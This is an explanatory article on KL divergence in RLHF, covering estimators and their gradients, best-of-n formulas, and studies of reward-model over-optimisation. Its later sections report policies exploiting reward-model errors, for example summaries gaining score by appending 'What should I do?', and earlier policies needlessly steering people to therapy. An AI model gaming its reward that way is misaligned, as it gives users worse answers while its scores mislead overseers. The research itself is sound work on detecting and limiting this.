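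Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each 50% of the time, while the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368. This average is never negative, even though a single log-ratio can be.

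The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Base-2 logarithms would give the result in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.368 nats is 0.53 bits. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2*, notes from a course on Lambert's textbook, explains KL divergence as extra code length. Compressing the policy's answers with a code designed for the reference model would take, on average, 0.53 more bits per answer than using a code designed for the policy.

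### Why the direction matters

Swapping the two models gives KL(reference ‖ policy), which averages over the reference model's answers instead. In the example, this divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.511. The two directions differ more when one model almost never gives an answer that the other gives often.

| How often b appears, reference to policy | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
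|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50% to 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

RLHF uses KL(policy ‖ reference). According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this direction penalizes the policy for giving probability to answers that the reference model would not give. The penalty for dropping an answer is comparatively small. If the reference model gives answers a and b half the time each, a policy that never gives b has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite.

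Papers disagree about which direction of KL divergence to call "reverse", so writing out the order of the two distributions avoids confusion. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for KL(policy ‖ reference), while *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for KL(reference ‖ policy).

### Tokens and whole answers

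A language model generates one token at a time, so an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6. The log-ratios are 0.693, 0 and 0.405, which add up to 1.099. The whole answer has a probability of 0.36 under the policy and 0.12 under the reference model, and ln(0.36/0.12) is also 1.099.

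The KL divergence is the average of this sum over the policy's answers. For the token at position t, one can hold the earlier text fixed and average over the possible next tokens, which gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that point. Adding up the positions gives

KL(policy ‖ reference) = E[ Σ KL_t ],

where KL_t is the divergence at position t and E averages over texts written by the policy.

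Some researchers report this total and others divide it by the number of tokens. A per-token figure of 0.02 nats means a total of 1 nat for a 50-token answer and 20 nats for a 1,000-token answer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 nats per token as its main limit, which comes to 60 nats over 200 tokens. Since preference tuning tends to lengthen answers, a policy's total can rise during training while its per-token figure stays the same.

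Even knowing the average answer length may not be enough to convert between KL per answer and KL per token. Sabbaghi and colleagues divide each answer's sum by its length before averaging. If a 10-token answer has a sum of 5 nats and a 990-token answer has a sum of 9.9, their method gives (0.5 + 0.01)/2, or 0.255 nats per token. Dividing the total of 14.9 nats by the total of 1,000 tokens gives 0.015.

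### Estimating the divergence from samples

Researchers can't sum over every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Instead, they draw answers from the policy and average the log-ratios. This estimate is unbiased (right on average) but noisy. In the two-answer example, each draw gives either 0.588 or −1.609. The standard deviation is 0.66, almost twice the KL divergence itself, and one draw in ten gives a negative estimate.

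Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator with two alternatives. If r is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the policy's, the three are

- k1 = −ln r, the plain log-ratio;
- k2 = ½(ln r)², which is never negative but is biased;
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r, which is never negative and is unbiased.

The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages zero over the policy's answers because the reference model's probabilities add up to 1. It also tends to be high when the log-ratio is low, so much of the noise cancels. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, with these results:

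| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, true KL of 0.005 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Standard deviation, true KL of 0.005 | 20 times the KL | 1.42 times | 1.42 times |
| Bias, true KL of 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Standard deviation, true KL of 0.5 | 2 times the KL | 1.73 times | 1.7 times |

At a KL divergence of 0.005, k1 needs 40,000 draws to get a standard error of 10% of the true value, while k3 needs about 200. At 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs about 290, so k3 has lost most of its advantage. In the two-answer example, k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

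On a tuned language model, k3 can do far worse than k1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 reviews for each of 512 prompts. With one review per prompt, k1 gave an average of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varies so much because of negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the tuned one writes very rarely. If the original model is e¹⁰ times as likely as the tuned one to write a review, k1 is −10 but k3 is about 22,000. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. They applied k3 to whole reviews, whereas training programs usually apply it to single tokens, for which the ratios tend to be less extreme.

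Their own estimator uses probabilities that the models have already computed. At each position in a sampled answer, it calculates the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the token that the policy picked. It is unbiased and cannot be negative, and it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. In five training runs with each estimator, the final reward and KL divergence varied much more with k1 than with theirs.

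### Why a correct estimate can train the policy wrongly

Limiting the KL divergence during training requires its gradient, which is how fast the divergence changes as the policy's weights change. Many developers have added an estimate of the divergence directly to the training loss, because software can differentiate it automatically. But changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the policy gives that answer. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it leaves out the second effect.

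In the two-answer example, the right-hand column gives the slope, meaning how fast each quantity rises as the policy's probability of answer a increases from 90%.

| | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| True KL(policy ‖ reference) | 0.368 | 2.20 |
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 4.44 |

When the estimators are used as losses, k1 adds noise but no penalty. k2 has the correct slope, even though it is a biased estimator. k3 has the slope of KL(reference ‖ policy) instead, and Tang and Munos prove that this holds in general. In the example, k3 penalises the loss of answer b twice as strongly as it should. It also penalises new behaviour too weakly. If the reference model gives b 0.1% of the time and the policy has raised that to 50%, the correct slope is 6.9 but k3's is 2.0.

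A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting the estimate from the reward, because the reinforcement learning algorithm then accounts for how often the policy gives each answer. According to *SeRL* (2025), RLOO and Reinforce++ subtract k1 from the reward, while GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, adds k3 to the loss. Shah and colleagues tried k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss when training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems.

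| Estimator | Where it goes | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

With a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward gave better test results than k3 in the loss. Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher than with k3 on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Some of this gain may come from a weaker effective penalty, because both methods also did better when β was lower.

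Tang and Munos found no such difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar problems with a β of 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached about the same training reward at each level of KL divergence. They suggest that the policy had moved so little that the two update directions were almost the same. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two policies started much further apart. In that experiment, the correct gradient reduced the KL divergence, while k3 made little progress. The divergence fell faster still when the gradient included each token's effect on later tokens, which a token-by-token loss ignores.

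Other work uses k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only k2 gave stable training for diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. The gradient of k2 is exact only if the current policy wrote the answers, but many systems train on answers from a slightly older version of the policy.

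### The best policy for a given penalty

The RLHF objective, average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference), has the exact solution on which DPO relies. For each prompt, the best policy is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving

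β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(policy ‖ π_opt).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals π_opt.

Suppose again that the reference model gives a and b equally often, and that a has a reward of 1 and b a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives a 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.5, the figures are 88% and 0.33 nats, and with β = 0.1, they are 99.995% and 0.69 nats. The 90% policy above is the best one when β is about 0.46.

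Putting k3 in the loss changes the solution, because the policy then trades reward against KL(reference ‖ policy). With β = 0.1, Tang and Munos's formula for this case gives a policy that chooses answer a 95% of the time and answer b in about one response in 21, compared with one in 22,000 under the intended penalty. Its KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.50 nats instead of 0.69.

### Penalty, target and budget

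Two runs with the same β can therefore end at different KL divergences if they use different losses. The scale of the reward also affects the KL divergence. The best policy depends on r and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. In the example, doubling the rewards at β = 1 would raise the best policy's KL divergence from 0.11 to 0.33 nats. A reward model's scale depends on its training data, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another.

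The KL divergence that a given β produces also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives answer a only 1% of the time, a β of 0.5 produces a policy that gives it 7% of the time, at 0.08 nats instead of 0.33. The reference model's probabilities also vary between real prompts, and on a prompt where every answer earns the same reward, the best policy is identical to the reference model. Training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the final KL divergence. The right scale for β depends on whether the KL divergence is totaled over the answer or averaged per token. For 200-token answers, a β of 0.05 on the total is the same penalty as a β of 10 on the per-token average.

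An adaptive β avoids some of this guesswork. The developer chooses a target KL divergence, and the training program raises β when the measured value is above the target and lowers it when the value is below. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the method as common and cites Ziegler and colleagues, who used it in 2019 to tune language models on human preferences. If the target is 6 nats and the reward model's scores are doubled, β rises and the policy still ends near 6 nats. However, noise in the KL estimate makes β fluctuate, and the KL divergence can stray from the target for a while.

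With a hard budget, training maximises the reward while keeping the KL divergence within a fixed limit. If the limit prevents the policy from reaching a higher reward, the solution has the same form as with a penalty, with β set so that the KL divergence equals the limit. In the two-answer example, a budget of 0.368 nats gives the same 90% policy as a β of 0.46. If the rewards then change, keeping β fixed leads to a different KL divergence, while keeping the budget fixed leads to a different β.

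An exact KL budget is easier to specify than to enforce. Sabbaghi and colleagues want a policy whose reward holds up after other developers fine-tune it, so they maximise the lowest reward among all models within a given KL divergence of the policy. In their derivation, a coefficient λ replaces this KL limit, and they tune λ directly. Training therefore uses a coefficient, much as an ordinary KL penalty does, and does not check that any particular budget holds.

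### What a reported KL divergence has to state

A figure such as "a KL divergence of 10" has little meaning without several details.

- Prompts: the figure is normally an average over a set of prompts. An average of 5 nats could mean 5 on every prompt, or 100 on one prompt in 20 and none on the rest.
- Temperature: this setting controls how random the sampling is. Halving it turns the 90% policy in the example into a 98.8% policy. If the reference model stays at 50%, the KL divergence rises from 0.37 to 0.63 nats although no weights have changed.
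- Direction: the order of the two models, written out.
- Unit: nats or bits, and per token or per answer.
- Reference model: Sabbaghi and colleagues, for instance, measure how far later fine-tuning moves a model that has already had safety training, so their figures leave out the movement during that training.

A KL estimate also depends on the estimator and the origin of the text. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, in the documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, the k3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the stated distribution. On any other text, such as a fixed set of human-written answers, the result is still never negative, but it does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

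### Practice in 2026

Developers now disagree about whether to use a penalty. Lambert still considers regularisation necessary when the reward is only a proxy for what people want, as it is in RLHF. The case for a penalty is weaker in mathematics and code, where a program checks the result and the reward therefore has fewer errors for the policy to exploit. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods k1 k2 k3 in RLHF* reports that DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, removes the KL constraint.

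The penalty can still help with such tasks. Large training runs often generate answers with an older copy of the policy so that generation and training can run at the same time. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles this way, runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stayed stable. Citing earlier work, they add that regularly resetting the reference model to the current policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses an exponential moving average as the reference, which changes gradually during training.

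Developers can still measure the KL divergence when they train without a penalty. The *Lecture 10* notes say that practitioners monitor it during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. But without a penalty, the value depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the task, so it no longer reflects a deliberate balance between raising the reward and staying close to the reference model.

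Resetting the reference model makes a reported KL divergence harder to interpret, because the divergence from the current reference falls to zero each time. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a β of 1, training raises the probability of the higher-reward response from 50% to 73%, and the logged KL divergence is 0.11 nats. After a reset, the same training raises the probability from 73% to 88%, and the logged value is 0.07 nats. The KL divergence from the original model is now 0.33 nats, nearly twice the sum of the logged values, and the policy is the same as a single run with half the β would have produced. Ten such rounds would be equivalent to one run with a tenth of the β, but the highest logged value would still be 0.11 nats.

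## How reward and win rate change as KL grows

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, which moves a model's output away from the reference model without changing any weights. It is the only common method whose win rate, Elo lead and KL divergence can all be calculated from n with simple formulas. The formulas assume that the same reward model picks the answer and judges the comparisons, and that no two answers get the same score.

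### Best-of-n worked out by hand

Comparing best-of-n with a single answer from the reference model involves n + 1 answers from the same distribution, so each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. Best-of-n loses only if the single answer scores highest, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1). By the same argument, best-of-m beats best-of-n with probability m/(m + n).

The odds are therefore m to n, a ratio of strengths, so best-of-n policies follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The Elo lead over a single answer is 400 · log₁₀(n), so each doubling of n adds about 120 points.

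For the KL divergence, let u be the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n · u^(n−1). The log-ratio of the two densities is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Under best-of-n, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

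KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | Win rate against one answer | Elo lead | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 120 | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 80.0% | 241 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 482 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 722 | 3.17 |

Going from 16 answers to 64 raises the win rate by only 4 percentage points, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, but it adds as many Elo points as going from 1 answer to 4.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) presents the KL formula as exact. Later work showed that it is an upper bound when answers are discrete, as text is. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, and the reward model prefers A. Best-of-4 then returns A 15 times in 16, and its KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, but the formula gives 3.17 for n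 = 64. Repeated answers also cause ties. If each tie counts as half a win, best-of-4's win rate is 72%, compared with 80% when there are no ties. The formula is accurate when the n answers are almost always different, which is usually true of long answers.

### When the reward model is wrong

A win rate of 98.5% shows only that best-of-64 finds answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose instead that the judge always picks the truly better answer, and that the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance, best-of-16 wins about 83% of comparisons with a single answer and best-of-64 about 90%. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality and the other half is error, so errors of this kind slow the improvement but never reverse it.

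A rare but systematic error can reverse it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else, and the reward model ranks all other answers perfectly. It then misranks only 0.2% of typical pairs.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate, reward model as judge | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| 31 | 2.5 | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
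| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 36.8% |

When the reward model chooses from n = 31 answers, about 3% of samples contain nonsense. At n = 1,000, 63% do, and the reward model picks the nonsense whenever it appears. The true win rate peaks near n = 31 and then falls below 50%, while results as scored by the reward model keep improving.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error as the share of typical pairs it gets wrong. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, best-of-n achieves an optimal win rate if n is well chosen. Too large an n leads to over-optimisation, which they call reward hacking. They propose a variant that penalises unlikely answers, and prove that its performance does not get worse as n grows.

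### Human preferences at different KL divergences

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this reversal in people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. The policies' KL divergence went up to about 250 nats, far more than best-of-n can reach in practice. Best-of-2048, the largest that Stiennon and colleagues tried, has a divergence of only 6.6 nats.

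Tests of the final reward models revealed faults that a policy could exploit. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored a summary higher about 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The posts in this test came from a forum for embarrassing stories, and the posters were not asking for advice.

The researchers also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, of pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. A measure that is informative about the reference model's answers can therefore become useless after tuning.

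When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, even though the reinforcement learning policy had moved further from the supervised model.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues plotted reward during training against the square root of the KL divergence and found a roughly straight line for much of each run. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the KL divergence.

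Their explanation starts from how the two quantities respond to a small change in the policy. The KL divergence grows with the square of the change, because it has its minimum, zero, at the reference model. The reward grows in proportion to the change, because the reference model is not at a maximum of the reward. Suppose the reference model gives answers a and b equally often, with a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b. Raising a to 60% increases the average reward by 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Raising it to 70% doubles the increase in reward to 0.2, but the KL divergence is about four times as large, at 0.082 nats. Even at 90%, where the reward has increased by 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, not far from the 0.32 that quadratic growth predicts.

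Best-of-n gives nearly the same relation. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 2, 4, 16 and 64 answers is on average 0.56, 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Each average is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence. The Elo lead computed from the reward model's scores rises faster, because the higher-scoring answer always wins, however small the difference.

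Bai and colleagues suggest using the line to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. They also speculate, without testing the idea, that training along the straight part of the curve may only concentrate the model on things it could already do, and that new skills would appear as a departure from the line.

### Separate reward models for training and testing

The straight line describes the reward that training optimises, so it can continue after the answers stop improving. To detect this without new human votes, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. They trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. This resembles an ordinary test on held-out data, except that the held-out data is used to fit a second reward model.

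The two reward models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did badly when a reward model with 52 billion parameters scored them. The KL penalty probably had little effect, since its weight was only 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1.

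The split cannot reveal an error that both halves of the data contain. For example, both reward models would learn the crowdworkers' preference for links, and their scores would agree while the policy added more links. The answers may therefore have stopped improving before the scores separate.

An average score can also combine over-optimisation on one kind of prompt with under-optimisation on another. In an earlier phase of the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising for harmlessness, on which a stock refusal already scores well, while helpfulness still had room to improve.

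### Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves

Measuring how quality changes along a whole curve requires many votes at many points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by treating a reward model as the truth. Their gold reward came from InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, for 100,000 comparisons in all.
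2. The researchers fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
3. They optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.
4. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method's gold reward curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and γ differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper's symbol for γ is β, but here β is the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

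| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(α − γd) | d(α − γ ln d) |
| d at the peak | α/2γ | e^(α/γ − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4γ | γ · e^(α/γ − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

For example, if α = 0.8 and γ = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2 (a KL of 4 nats) with a gain of 0.8, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain would disappear at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. If α = 0.8 and γ = 0.3 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 28 nats with a gain of 1.6, and the gain disappears at 207 nats, which training can exceed by running longer.

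Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at very small KL divergences, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Neither formula fit the proxy reward well.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and larger proxies had a smaller γ, so their curves peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a large improvement over training on 2,000, but training four times on the same 2,000 gave none.

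The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. The comparison covers only these two sizes.

### Why the gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues link α and γ to different forms of Goodhart's law. Random error in the proxy makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, which lowers α. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and therefore γ, mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

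The sampled answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", are an example of this. With n = 10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n between 100 and 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

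The pothole's score shows that the gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between people's labels and what they want, so over-optimisation in practice could begin earlier than these curves suggest. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, and any errors they have in common would not lower the gold reward.

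Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the fall, because the reward model learns from the kinds of answers the policy now gives. If each of k rounds starts with a new reward model and covers an equal share of d, the formula implies an extra gain of γ · d · ln k. In the example with a peak gain of 1.6, four rounds would raise the gain at that distance to 3.8. This estimate holds only if the coefficients stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when k is large.

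Bai and colleagues tested the benefit of new data directly, using two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. The first set came from the early models, while two-thirds of the second came from later ones, including policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second, more varied set.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths. Stronger penalties made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same as in the run without a penalty. Training without a penalty and stopping earlier would therefore have given the same gold reward.

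The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence and so widened the gap between the two rewards. Limiting the divergence still prevented over-optimisation, but a penalty did this no better than early stopping.

The result comes from one size of policy and one size of proxy, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to training settings. They trained with PPO, which limits how much the policy can change in each update and so slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. The result is therefore weak evidence about current systems that use other algorithms or train on answers from older copies of the policy.

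### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

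Win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged most and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other methods did at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. Among the largest models, most runs with a loose KL constraint did best within the first quarter of the data and got worse with further training, so even one full pass through the dataset can be too much.

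Rafailov and colleagues argue that the fall occurs because the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two compared answers have changed relative to each other. Suppose the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 equally often, one labeller prefers answer 1, and another prefers answer 2. The loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives the two answers equally often, whether it gives each half the time or gives both very rarely and almost always gives answer 3, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

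The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

Training statistics poorly predicted a model's position on the curve. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer had little or no correlation with its win rate. For IPO the two were weakly correlated, but only because larger models did better on both. A length penalty changed the win rate at each level of KL divergence but did not eliminate the fall, so exploiting length is only part of the cause.

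### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published that September, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K, based on M comparisons, can then improve average quality by at most

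σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this formula gives the square-root relation again, this time as an upper limit on what a given amount of movement can achieve. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their straight line might be such a limit. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore at best find the best of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

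Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that achieve a gain of the same order. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second term from 7.6 to 14.5 nats but increases the greatest possible gain by only 38%.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using prompts from Arena. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

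That peak closely followed the square root of ln M. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, was between 0.970 and 0.992 when the labels had no noise and between 0.947 and 0.963 when they had random errors. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, which weakens the evidence for this exact formula. The square root of ln M fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M was slightly better with noisy labels, but the difference was not significant with or without noise. Growth in proportion to M or the square root of M fitted much worse in every case, which is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly.

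The fits are to the height of the peak rather than the KL divergence where it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly. The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons, and with such a proxy an excessive budget brings no further gain but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences or policies trained with reinforcement learning, but they got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate such training.

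### How to read a plot of win rate against KL

On a plot of reward or win rate against KL divergence, each point is one policy, such as a checkpoint, a model trained with a particular β, or best-of-n for one value of n. The KL axis often has a square-root scale, which turns the early gains in reward into a roughly straight line. At a KL divergence of zero, the win rate is the reference model's own win rate against the opponent, which is 50% if the opponent is also the reference model.

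On a plot of win rate against KL divergence, the frontier is the highest win rate reached at each divergence. Beyond the peak, a policy can have the same win rate as one with a much lower divergence. The policy with the lower divergence is usually the safer choice, because its answers are closer to those the reward model was trained on.

Sampling error alone can make win rate appear to peak and then fall as KL grows. With 500 decisive votes per checkpoint, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point dip is not evidence of over-optimisation. Picking the highest of 20 checkpoints also overstates its win rate, just as picking the best of 27 variants does on Arena. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its win rate on another.

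Which of two training methods has the higher win rate can depend on the KL divergence at which they are compared. Suppose method A wins 68%, 70% and 58% of comparisons with the reference model at 5, 20 and 80 nats, while method B wins 60%, 70% and 75%. A is better at 5 nats, the two are equal at 20, and B is better at 80. A is therefore the better choice if the trained model must stay close to the reference model, and otherwise B is. Comparing only the final checkpoints would mainly reflect how long each method was trained.

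Both models' KL divergences also have to be measured from the same reference model. Even then, best-of-n and reinforcement learning are hard to compare by KL. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

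The choice of judge affects these curves as much as the choice of axis. If the reward model used for training also judges the comparisons, best-of-n's curve can never fall, even if the answers get worse. In the experiment with KL penalties, the penalty would have looked like an improvement at every divergence if judged by proxy reward, but it did not improve the gold reward. A judge from outside the training process can reveal this difference if it doesn't share the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as such a judge, but it favours long answers, as people often do, so their curves may understate how much the summaries deteriorated.

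Human votes are a useful check even if a developer can afford to collect them at only a few KL divergences. With 500 decisive votes at each of five divergences, a fall in win rate from 70% to 60% would be clearly larger than sampling error.

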